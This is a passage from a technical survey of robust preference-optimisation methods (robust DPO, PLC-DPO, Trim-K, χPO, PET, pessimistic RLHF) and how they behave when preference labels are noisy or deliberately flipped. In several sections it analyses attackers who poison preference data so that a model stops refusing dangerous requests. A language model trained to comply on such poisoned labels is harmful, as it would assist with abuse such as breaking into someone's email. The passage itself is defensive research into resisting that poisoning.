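Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use a loss $\ell$ for which $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)$ is always the same constant $K$. One example is $\ell(m)=\sigma(-m)$, where $K=1$. Averaging such a loss over random flips gives

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon K$$

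The flips rescale the loss and add a constant, so the model with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest loss on noisy ones. This holds for any $\varepsilon$ below one half, so we don't need to know its exact value.

The sigmoid version is also bounded. It has the same shape as KTO's loss with equal weight on good and bad ratings, so a label that strongly contradicts the model barely changes it, whether the label is right or wrong. KTO was still vulnerable to the vote-poisoning attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, which changed the model more under KTO than under DPO.

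A symmetric loss also discards information about how strongly people prefer a response. Whether 55% or 95% of people prefer it, the loss is lowest when the model's margin for that response is as large as possible. Nishimori and colleagues prove that ranking the responses correctly is enough for the trained model to achieve a higher true reward than the reference model, but they don't prove that it achieves the highest reward possible.

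They extend the argument to errors that are more common in one direction. Suppose the first response is better in 80% of pairs and annotators always label those correctly, but mislabel half of the others. Swapping the positions at random turns this into ordinary random noise at a rate of $0.8\times0+0.2\times0.5=10\%$. The proof requires each error rate to be below one half, and the errors to depend on nothing else about the pair. Their own example of one-sided noise is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's. This breaks the first condition, because the annotator is wrong every time GPT-3.5's answer is better.

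### Distributionally robust weights

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst data distribution within a set distance of the logged data. Applied directly to preference pairs, it gives more weight to pairs with a high loss, and wrongly labelled pairs tend to have a high loss. Dr.DPO, a 2024 method from this family, therefore gives a pair less weight as its loss rises.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the worst case but confine it to the label. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate $q$ of the share of people who prefer the first response. It trains on the least favourable share within a radius set by $\rho$. When the model favours the first response, that share is

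$$\hat p=\max\big\{0,\;q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big\}$$

With $\rho=0.1$, a 95% preference becomes 88%, which lowers the fitted margin from 2.94 to 2.00. A 70% preference becomes 56%, which lowers the margin from 0.85 to 0.22, so the model stays unsure where people were unsure. But if a pair has only one vote, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the square root is zero and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing single votes, for example to 0.9. Every pair then gets the same adjustment, which amounts to stronger label smoothing once the model agrees with the label. The method therefore suits data with several annotators, or with scores from a language model, better than a log of single thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes.

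In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) guard against changes in the mix of groups the data comes from, the prompts within a group, and the labels, all at once. They assume the worst possible label flips up to a set share, which is the same as conservative DPO whenever the model agrees with the label. They also put more weight on whichever group has the highest loss. This makes sense if the group is rare or hard to learn, but if its loss is high because its labels contradict each other, the extra weight also goes to the wrong labels.

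### Clean, flipped or tied

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, let the model correct labels as it trains. For each pair, the method subtracts a running average from the margin and divides by a running standard deviation to get a score $z$. It then calculates three weights, which sum to one:

$$q_{\text{clean}}\propto \pi_{\text{clean}}\,e^{z/\tau_{\text{dir}}},\qquad q_{\text{flip}}\propto \pi_{\text{flip}}\,e^{-z/\tau_{\text{dir}}},\qquad q_{\text{tie}}\propto \pi_{\text{tie}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau_{\text{tie}}}$$

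The $\pi$ values are starting weights, and the $\tau$ values set how sharply the weights respond to $z$. The corrected loss is

$$q_{\text{clean}}\,L(m)+q_{\text{flip}}\,L(-m)+q_{\text{tie}}\,\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

The first term follows the label, the second reverses it, and the third pulls the margin towards zero. With equal starting weights and both $\tau$ values at 1, a pair with $z=-2$ gets a flip weight of 0.96, so training almost completely reverses its label. At $z=0$ all three weights are one third. PLC-DPO treats this as no evidence about the label and uses ordinary DPO for the pair. Training also begins with a period of ordinary DPO, because early margins carry little information about which labels are wrong.

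Reversing labels improved PLC-DPO's results. Across four test sets, the full method won 59.0% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, but only 51.6% without the flip term and 48.9% without the warm-up and the confidence rule. In Yeh and Li's cleaning experiments, by contrast, removing suspect pairs usually worked better than reversing them. One difference is that PLC-DPO reverses labels by degrees and can revise those reversals later in training.

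The average flip weight does not estimate the share of labels that are wrong. It was 0.27 when Cho, Ahn and Yun reversed 5% of the labels and 0.47 when they reversed 30%. Because $z$ measures a pair against the average, some pairs will look flipped even when every label is correct. With 20% of the labels reversed, a randomly chosen reversed pair had a higher flip weight than an unaltered one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Cho, Ahn and Yun acknowledge that the evidence can mislead when the model and its reference share systematic errors.

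### Trim-K

Unlike the methods above, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) assumes an attacker who chooses the most damaging labels to reverse. It builds on their earlier result that, in a log-linear model, reversing a label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount. The size of the shift is $s_i=\beta\lVert v_i\rVert$, where $v_i$ is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses. This size doesn't depend on which response the label favours, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't disguise it. Given an upper limit $K$ on the number of flips, Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the largest $s_i$ before training, without trying to work out which labels are wrong.

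Let $F$ be the average loss on the full log with correct labels and $F_G$ the same average over the kept pairs $G$. Let $\tilde F_G$ be the loss that the developer actually minimises, on the kept pairs with the labels as received. If $A$ is the set of flipped pairs and $N$ the size of the log, the error in the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla\tilde F_G-\nabla F=\underbrace{\big(\nabla F_G-\nabla F\big)}_{\text{clean bias}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N-K}\sum_{i\in A\cap G}\beta\,v_i}_{\text{surviving attack}}$$

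The clean bias comes from removing pairs that may have been fine. The surviving attack comes from flipped pairs that scored too low to be removed. If $\delta$ is the largest score among the kept pairs and $S$ is the sum of the removed scores, the clean bias is at most $(K\delta+S)/N$ and the surviving attack is at most $K\delta/(N-K)$.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, up to 100 of them flipped, and the 100 largest scores are all 0.15 while the rest are 0.05. Trimming lowers the limit on the attack's gradient shift from $100\times0.15/1000=0.015$ to 0.0056. But the bound on the clean bias is 0.020, which is more than the untrimmed limit. For any set of scores, the bias bound $(K\delta+S)/N$ is at least as large as the untrimmed limit $S/N$. Trim-K is therefore worthwhile only when the clean bias is well below its bound, which happens if the removed pairs would affect training in much the same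 way as the others.

Yang and colleagues trained a log-linear model on 160,000 pairs from the public Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels reversed, and measured its KL divergence from a model trained on the correct labels. When the attacker reversed the highest-scoring pairs, the divergence was 0.155 with ordinary DPO and 0.018 with Trim-K, which removed exactly those pairs. Trimming helped much less against an attack aimed at a particular target model. With the same penalty on moving away from the reference, the divergence was 0.130 without trimming and 0.118 with it. At lower attack rates, the penalty and the data lost to trimming could do more harm than the attack.

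Soft-Trim-K reduces the weight of the top $K$ pairs instead of deleting them. It ended at 0.064 against the first attack and 0.123 against the second. For both versions, the guarantee fails if the attacker flips more than $K$ labels, and setting $K$ high to be safe loses more good data.

### Results by noise rate and type

The most informative comparison includes errors that follow a rule. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and reversed labels either at random or by a length rule that made the log favour shorter answers. Their method, GAPO, slightly changes the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the average margin in a batch, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall furthest. The table shows how often the trained models ranked test pairs correctly.

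| Labels reversed | DPO, random | Dr.DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

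Reversing 10% of labels at random lowered DPO's performance by one percentage point, while reversing 10% based on length lowered it by almost twelve. Dr.DPO held up when 10% were reversed based on length, but from 20% it did worse than chance and worse than DPO. This may be because Dr.DPO gives the least weight to the labels with the highest loss. Once the model has learned to prefer shorter answers, those are the correct labels that favour longer ones. GAPO's performance declined more slowly, but once 40% of labels were reversed it was no better than DPO.

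GAPO also doesn't reliably detect wrong labels. In a test where 20% of labels were randomly flipped, only 30% of the labels in the fifth it weighted lowest were wrong. It takes about twice as long per step as SimPO, a version of DPO without a reference model.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, provide one of the few comparisons that measure safety. They trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and had a separate model judge whether the answers were safe. PORT weights each token position in a pair separately, giving less weight where the model finds the rejected response's token much more likely than the preferred response's. The last column shows results when labels were more likely to be wrong for pairs of responses with similar rewards.

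| Method | 20% random | 30% random | 40% random | 40%, mostly close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45% | 42% | 38% | 38% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 48% | – | – |
| Robust DPO | – | 49% | – | – |
| Dr.DPO | – | 50% | 48% | 44% |
| PORT | 56% | 55% | 53% | 49% |

Every robust loss produced more safe answers than DPO, and conservative and robust DPO performed almost the same. Even with the best method, nearly half the answers were unsafe, so at these noise rates a better loss would not be an adequate safeguard by itself. Both Dr.DPO and PORT handled random errors better than errors concentrated on close pairs.

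Zhu and colleagues also show why reducing the weight of suspect pairs can do harm. With random label flips, their condition for an improvement fails near the start of training, when the model can't yet tell good pairs from bad and reducing weights removes more signal than noise. The warm-up in PLC-DPO addresses the same problem.

Cho, Ahn and Yun tested PLC-DPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, comparing its answers to 80 prompts with those of a DPO model trained on unaltered labels. PLC-DPO won 67% of the comparisons when 5% of its training labels were reversed and 62% when 30% were. Over the same range, ROPO, which combines a noise-tolerant loss with repeated filtering, went from 56% to 57%, and Dr.DPO fell from 51% to 34%. With 80 prompts, chance can move a win rate by five points or more, and both PLC-DPO and ROPO scored higher at 20% noise than at 10%. The results table also lists "rDPO", but the paper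 cites work on length bias for that baseline, so those results may not be for Chowdhury and colleagues' loss.

Without added noise, conservative DPO won only about 46% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, averaged over three models and seven test sets, so smoothing labels that are mostly right hurts performance. Dr.DPO tied with ordinary DPO at about 50%, and PLC-DPO won 59%. A gain without added noise is plausible because UltraFeedback already contains mistakes and near-ties. When Cho, Ahn and Yun replaced 30% of the pairs with exact ties, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. The results also depend on the judge: on AlpacaEval 2 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PLC-DPO led ROPO by 2.4 points when a reward model judged the responses, but by only 0.25 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged responses to 200 of the prompts.

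### When most labels on a topic are wrong

In the earlier log of 1,000 pairs, an attacker who could read the data placed all 100 wrong labels among the 150 pairs about dangerous requests. The overall error rate is 10%, but two thirds of the labels on those 150 pairs are wrong. The table shows what the model learns from them under each loss, again treating them as repeats of one comparison, with $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that refuses 90% of the time.

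| Loss | Fitted margin for refusal | Refusal rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.69 | 0.9% |
| Conservative DPO, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | −0.55 | 3.7% |
| Robust DPO, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | −0.89 | 0.1% |
| R³M, $\lambda=0.2$ | −2.20 | almost 0% |

Robust DPO makes things worse. It assumes that flips have pulled the labels towards an even split, so it moves its estimate away from 50%. Here, 33% of the labels support refusal, which it corrects to $(0.333-0.1)/0.8=29\%$. R³M does more damage because it caps the influence of labels that contradict the model, which are now the 50 correct ones. With a symmetric loss, the model would follow the majority completely.

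PLC-DPO faces the same problem. Its margin measures change from the reference model, so it starts at zero on every pair and doesn't reflect that the reference model usually refuses. As training moves the model toward the majority labels, the honest labels favoring refusal start to look flipped. Trim-K removes pairs without using their labels, so on average it leaves the two-to-one ratio unchanged unless the wrong labels are concentrated on the highest-scoring pairs. If it removed all 150 pairs, the model would at best keep its original refusal rate.

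Knowing which pairs concern dangerous requests is not enough either. TPO could treat them as a group, but giving that group more weight would only strengthen a majority that is wrong. What helps is the error rate within the group. With $\varepsilon=2/3$, the correction behind robust DPO becomes

$$\frac{1/3-2/3}{1-4/3}=1$$

and the model learns that refusal is always right. Chowdhury and colleagues exclude rates above one half, for the good reason that labels alone can't reveal them. A trusted judge can. If she rechecks 60 randomly chosen refusal pairs and finds 40 wrong, the true rate is probably between 54% and 77%, which is enough to show that the majority is mistaken. In this log she might as well relabel all 150 pairs. In a log a thousand times larger, the same 60 checks would give nearly the same information, although the correction would still assume that errors within the topic were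 random.

User identities could also help if a few people supplied most of the wrong labels, though telling which users were honest would still require some trusted labels. A separate reward model can also flag suspect labels, as in Yeh and Li's majority vote. It has to be trained on other data, since a reward model trained on these 150 labels would reproduce the wrong ones.

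## Conservative updates: limiting how far the data can move the model

When most labels on a topic are wrong, a model trained with a robust loss can learn the wrong preference as readily as one trained with ordinary DPO. A conservative update limits the damage without identifying the wrong labels. It can keep the trained model close to the reference model, as the KL penalty does, or it can use pessimism, which scores each response by the lowest reward consistent with the data. Under pessimism, a response gains little from a high estimated reward that few comparisons support.

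### Why the highest estimate misleads

Suppose the model has three possible responses to the request for help getting into an ex-partner's email account. It can refuse and offer advice, refuse without explanation, or describe the method in a short story. The log contains many comparisons between the two refusals and almost none involving stories. A reward model fitted to it might give these estimates:

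| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Estimated reward | Lowest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with advice | 60% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Bare refusal | 39.9% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Instructions as a story | 0.1% | −1.0 | 1.8 | −1.2 |

A learner that maximises the estimated reward chooses the story, whose reward it overestimates most. A pessimistic learner compares the values in the last column and chooses the refusal with advice.

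Choosing responses by their estimated reward tends to favor overestimated ones, even when nobody has tampered with the data. Suppose 100 responses that rarely appear in the data each have a true reward of −1, and their estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 estimates will average about 1.5, well above the good refusal's 1.0. Corruption makes such overestimates more likely, because one reversed label can determine the estimate for a response that appears in only one comparison.

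### Coverage and the weakness of the KL penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well a log covers a policy $\pi$ by

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

assuming that the reference model wrote the logged responses. The coefficient is 1 for the reference model itself, and a higher value means worse coverage. For a policy that always gives the same response, it is one divided by that response's reference probability. That makes it 1.7 for the refusal with advice and 1,000 for the story.

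This coefficient limits how much the reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. If $e(y)$ is the error on response $y$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|e(y)|\;\le\;\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,e(y)^2}$$

In the example, the reward model looks accurate because its root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is 0.11. The inequality limits its average error to 0.14 for a policy that always refuses with advice, and to 3.4 for one that always tells the story.

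The KL penalty only loosely reflects this danger, because it grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Making a response 1,000 times as likely adds 6.9 to its log-ratio, which means a penalty of 0.69 in reward at $\beta=0.1$. The story's estimated reward is 0.8 higher than the good refusal's, so the exact KL-penalised solution still gives the story 83% of the time. If rewards span a range $R$, the KL penalty allows a response's probability to grow by a factor of up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, or 22,000 for $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$.

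### Chi-squared preference optimization

DPO has the same weakness, since its loss comes from the solution to the KL-penalised objective. Chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO, changes one function in that loss. Let $z=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be a response's new probability divided by its old one. Where DPO uses $\log z$, χPO uses $z+\log z$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\mathrm{PO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\phi(z_w)-\phi(z_l)\big]\Big),\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z$$

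Huang and colleagues also cap the size of the margin. The extra $z$ corresponds to adding a second penalty, on the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(z-1)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,(C^\pi-1)$$

χPO therefore penalises poor coverage directly.

Suppose corrupted labels give a response an undeserved advantage of $3\beta$ over a response whose probability stays the same. Let $z$ be the factor by which training multiplies the favoured response's probability. Under DPO, $\log z=3$, so $z$ is about 20. Under χPO, $z+\log z$ equals 1 when the probability is unchanged, so the equation is $z+\log z=4$ and $z$ is about 2.9. For larger advantages, $z$ grows roughly in proportion to the advantage under χPO and exponentially under DPO.

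The next table applies each rule to the three responses, using the same estimated rewards and the exact solution of each objective.

| Rule | Refusal with advice | Bare refusal | Story | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 40% | 0.1% | 0.84 |
| Highest estimate | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1.00 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=0.1$ | 17% | 0.6% | 83% | −0.66 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=1$ | 67% | 33% | 0.2% | 0.86 |
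| χPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 89% | 10% | 0.8% | 0.94 |
| Highest lower limit | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

A stronger KL penalty suppresses the story but also prevents most of the model's possible improvement on the refusals. With the best $\beta$, the KL penalty gives an average reward of about 0.89. χPO is also less sensitive to $\beta$. At $\beta=0.01$, χPO gives the story 8% of the time, while the KL-penalised policy almost always gives it.

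Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, χPO's shortfall against any chosen policy $\pi^*$ is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. The log only has to cover the good policy. DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy it might choose.

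In one example, two responses are so rare that about one log in seven contains neither. When both are missing, two reward functions that disagree about which rare response is good fit the log equally well. If the learner picks the wrong function, DPO with a small $\beta$ strongly favours the bad response, and with a large $\beta$ it learns too little. χPO's shortfall against the safe, common response shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

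This theory assumes honest labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues show that no method can offer the same kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences, which may be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The theory also assumes that the reference model wrote the logged responses. If an older model wrote them, a policy can stay close to the reference model and still give answers that the log has no information about.

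In an experiment on summarising Reddit posts, Huang and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with both losses. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the summaries to a baseline.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
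| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference is within the margin of error at the standard setting in the first row. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates too much training or too weak a penalty. The researchers did not corrupt any labels or measure safety.

### A supervised loss as a form of pessimism

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show that adding an imitation loss to DPO can make it pessimistic. They begin with a contest between a policy and a reward function. For each policy, an imagined adversary chooses a reward function that fits the logged preferences well but makes the policy look as bad as possible compared with a baseline. The learner wants the policy that does best under this treatment. Under certain conditions, the contest reduces to a single loss:

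$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline's responses, and $\eta$ sets its weight.

Their example has three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with reference probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. The log contains one comparison, in which $a$ beats $b$. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of $b$'s probability to $a$'s, so it reaches its minimum whenever $b$ has probability zero and $a$ does not. A model that gives $a$ half the time and $c$ half the time therefore minimizes the loss, even though $c$ is the worst response and does not appear in the log. Adding $-\log\pi_\theta(a)$ to the loss leaves only one solution, which is always to give $a$.

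The choice of baseline matters when labels are wrong. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues use the preferred response in each pair as the baseline, and the extra term trains the model to imitate it. If someone has reversed the label on the email request, the model is trained to give the instructions. Liu and colleagues also allow the starting model's own responses as a baseline, which would pull this model back towards refusing.

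The reduction to a single loss requires the class of reward functions to be convex, or nearly so, meaning that the average of any two functions in the class is also in the class. Linear functions meet this condition, but large neural networks generally don't. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity, the combined loss can still favour poorly covered responses. The experimental evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues report better results than DPO on two general benchmarks, but in a later comparison on summarisation, the combined loss had a win rate of 34.0% against DPO's 38.8%.

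### Pessimistic reward models

That comparison comes from Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, who build pessimism into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps:

1. Sample several answers to a prompt, 64 in the main experiments, and pick the one with the highest reward.
2. Lower that answer's reward relative to a reference answer.
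3. Keep the reward model's loss on the logged comparisons low, so that it doesn't become pessimistic about everything.

An answer keeps a high reward only if lowering that reward would contradict the comparisons. The developer can then train the language model on this reward without a KL penalty.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarisation, again with 1-billion-parameter models. A larger language model judged how often the summaries beat ones written by people. The table shows results after PPO training, with the KL divergence from the reference model in brackets.

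| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, the model trained on the ordinary reward collapsed, while the one trained on the pessimistic reward did well even though it moved far from the reference model. So distance from the reference model is an imperfect measure of danger, and the KL penalty can rule out good policies. But the best results with the two reward models were almost the same, so on this task PET mostly replaced the KL penalty without improving on it.

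PET can correct only the overestimates it finds. If the starting model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 64 answers has a 6% chance of including one. PET also has to stay consistent with the logged comparisons, so it would preserve a wrong preference that many of them support. Xu and colleagues did not test PET with corrupted labels.

### Pessimism that allows for an attacker

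Mandal and colleagues add an explicit allowance for corruption. Their attacker reads the log and rewrites a share $\varepsilon$ of the records. The records compare sequences of $H$ actions, such as the turns of a conversation, and the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Mandal and colleagues assume the learner knows $\varepsilon$ and proceed in three steps.

**Trimmed likelihood.** The learner looks for reward weights $\theta$ that explain the best-fitting $1-\varepsilon$ of the records:

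$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\;\max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)N}\;\sum_{n\in S}\log P_\theta(o_n\mid x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the difference in features between the two sequences in record $n$, and $o_n$ is the label. Finding the exact answer is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between fitting the weights and keeping the records those weights make most likely, until the improvement is small. Because the attacker can also change the features, the algorithm first rescales them and removes outliers.

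Trimming alone can backfire in the same way as R³M. In the earlier log where an attacker left 50 labels for refusal and 100 for compliance, the honest labels contradict the majority, so they are among the most likely to be removed.

**A confidence set of rewards.** The learner therefore keeps every set of weights that explains the data nearly as well as $\hat\theta$:

$$\Theta=\Big\{\theta:\ \tfrac1N\sum_{n}\log\frac{P_\theta(o_n\mid x_n)}{P_{\hat\theta}(o_n\mid x_n)}\ge-\zeta\Big\},\qquad \zeta=6\varepsilon H\sqrt d+\frac{2d}{N}\log\frac{HN}{\delta}$$

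The first part of the allowance $\zeta$ covers corruption and stays the same as the log grows, because a larger log contains more corrupted records. The second part covers chance and shrinks.

**A pessimistic policy.** The learner then chooses the policy with the best guaranteed advantage over a reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\big[V^\pi(\theta)-V^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\theta)\big]$$

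where $V^\pi(\theta)$ is the average total reward of policy $\pi$ under weights $\theta$. In practice, the algorithm finds a good policy for the current reward, adjusts the reward within $\Theta$ to make that policy look worse, and repeats. It then trains the final policy on the average of the rewards it has tried.

In the refusal example, an ordinary 95% confidence interval puts compliance's reward lead between 0.35 and 1.03, so allowing for chance alone still favours compliance. But if any 100 labels may be wrong, all 150 honest labels could have favoured refusal. Neither compliance nor refusal then has a guaranteed advantage, so the cautious choice is to keep the reference model's refusal rate of 90%. The losses compared earlier all produced refusal rates of 3.7% or less.

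This caution also blocks correct updates. A learner that allows for 100 wrong labels on any topic needs more than 200 unanimous pairs on that topic to determine the majority with certainty.

The theorem's constants are stricter still. A reward of zero for every response predicts each label with probability one half, for an average loss of 0.693, so it belongs to $\Theta$ whenever $6\varepsilon H\sqrt d$ is at least 0.693. With one step and 100 features, this happens once $\varepsilon$ reaches 1.2%. All policies score the same under a zero reward, so none can then have a guaranteed advantage over the reference. A developer would have to use a smaller allowance, which gives up the formal guarantee.

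### Three assumptions about coverage

The bound on the remaining error depends on what the log covers. The table leaves out constants and assumes a very large log.

| Coverage assumption | What the log must vary | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | Every feature | Nearly $\varepsilon$ |
| Low relative condition number | The features that distinguish the target policy from logged behaviour | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ |
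| Low relative condition number and bounded generalised coverage ratio | The same features, and especially those typical of the target policy | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ |

When coverage is uniform, the trimmed estimate is accurate enough to use without a confidence set. Under the weaker assumptions, the learner needs pessimism to avoid policies that depend on poorly covered features.

To halve the error, a developer would have to cut corruption roughly in half under uniform coverage, to a quarter of its original level under the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ bound, and to a sixteenth under the $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ bound. At $\varepsilon=1\%$, $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.10 and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ is 0.32. The "nearly $\varepsilon$" rate for uniform coverage is precisely $\varepsilon\,e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$, which is 0.086 here. This is only slightly below 0.10, so uniform coverage greatly improves on the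 $\sqrt\varepsilon$ rate only when corruption is rarer than 1%.

The $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ comes from the algorithm as well as the data. To adjust the reward, the learner needs an estimate of how the best achievable value changes with the weights. In the middle case, it computes this slope from value estimates that are off by about $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the final bound includes the square root of that error. With the extra coverage condition, Mandal and colleagues can estimate the slope directly.

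Coverage matters because an attacker can concentrate all the corruption on one topic. With $\varepsilon=1\%$, this produces an error rate of 6.7% within a topic that makes up 15% of the log, but 67% within one that makes up 1.5%. The uniform-coverage theorem excludes the worst cases by requiring every feature to have coverage of at least $5\varepsilon$. A feature that is 1 for refusing a dangerous request and 0 otherwise varies in only 15% of the pairs in the example, while the theorem would require at least 50% when $\varepsilon=10\%$.

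These results are far from chatbot training. For one step, 100 features and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ theorem requires on the order of $10^{16}$ pairs, ignoring constant factors. Mandal and colleagues tested their methods only in a simulated grid world.

### Better bounds for corrupted labels

A simpler method can do better if the attacker changes only labels. Zhou and colleagues, who also assume linear rewards, replace trimming with a corrected logistic loss equivalent to the one in robust DPO. They then build a confidence region around the estimate and choose a pessimistic policy, as before. When the log covers the target policy, their error bound is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ for Mandal and colleagues. With uniform coverage, it is proportional to $\varepsilon/\xi$, where $\xi$ measures how well the log covers the least-covered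 feature.

Their analysis also explains how pessimistic RLHF can need less coverage than DPO. Pessimistic RLHF can discount any policy that the data covers poorly, so only the target policy needs good coverage. DPO has no measure of uncertainty, so its bound depends on how well the data covers the worst-covered policy it could represent.

Zhou and colleagues found that the uniform-coverage bound in an earlier version of the Mandal paper omitted a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The July 2026 version includes an exponential factor in that bound. Such factors can make a bound useless in practice even when its rate is good.

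Both analyses rely on linear models. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, drop this assumption by changing the loss in χPO. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the first response winning, and let $o$ be 1 if the log says it won and 0 if not. Square χPO minimises

$$(p-o)^2,\qquad p=\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\phi(z_1)-\phi(z_0)\big]\Big)$$

This loss never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. At a margin of 3, a reversed label has a weight of only 0.086 in the update, compared with 0.953 under the logarithmic loss. The chi-squared term separately limits how far any response's probability can rise.

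The error has two terms, both multiplied by $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$. One shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and the other, $\sqrt\varepsilon$, stays the same no matter how large the log is. Like χPO, the method assumes that the reference model wrote the responses, that the learner can represent the ideal policy, and that rewards are bounded.

| Analysis | What the attacker can change | Reward or policy class | Remaining error |
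|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Chosen labels and responses | Linear | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, or $\sqrt\varepsilon$ with more coverage |
| Zhou and colleagues, linear analysis | Chosen labels | Linear | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ |
| Zhou and colleagues, Square χPO | Labels that chance selects | General | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ |

The guarantee in the last row assumes a weaker attacker, which is a serious limitation for safety. Square χPO assumes that each label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of coming from a corrupt source, so its guarantee does not cover an attacker who concentrates wrong labels on the refusal pairs.

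### What conservatism costs and what it misses

A conservative update preserves the reference model's faults along with its strengths. In the refusal example, staying at the reference leaves the model complying with one dangerous request in ten. χPO has the same problem with rare responses, because its penalty depends on how rare a response is, regardless of whether the response's advantage is real or corrupted. If the story in the first example had been much better than either refusal, with its estimated reward unchanged, χPO would still have given it only 0.8% of the time.

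Limiting how far the model can move from the reference model also offers little protection against bad answers that the reference model already gives. The vote-poisoning attack in *LLM Hypnosis* relies on such answers, and it worked even though KTO and DPO both use a reference model. If the reference model gives a false answer half the time, a policy that always gives it has a coverage coefficient of only 2. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.69, which is a reward penalty of only 0.07 at $\beta=0.1$.

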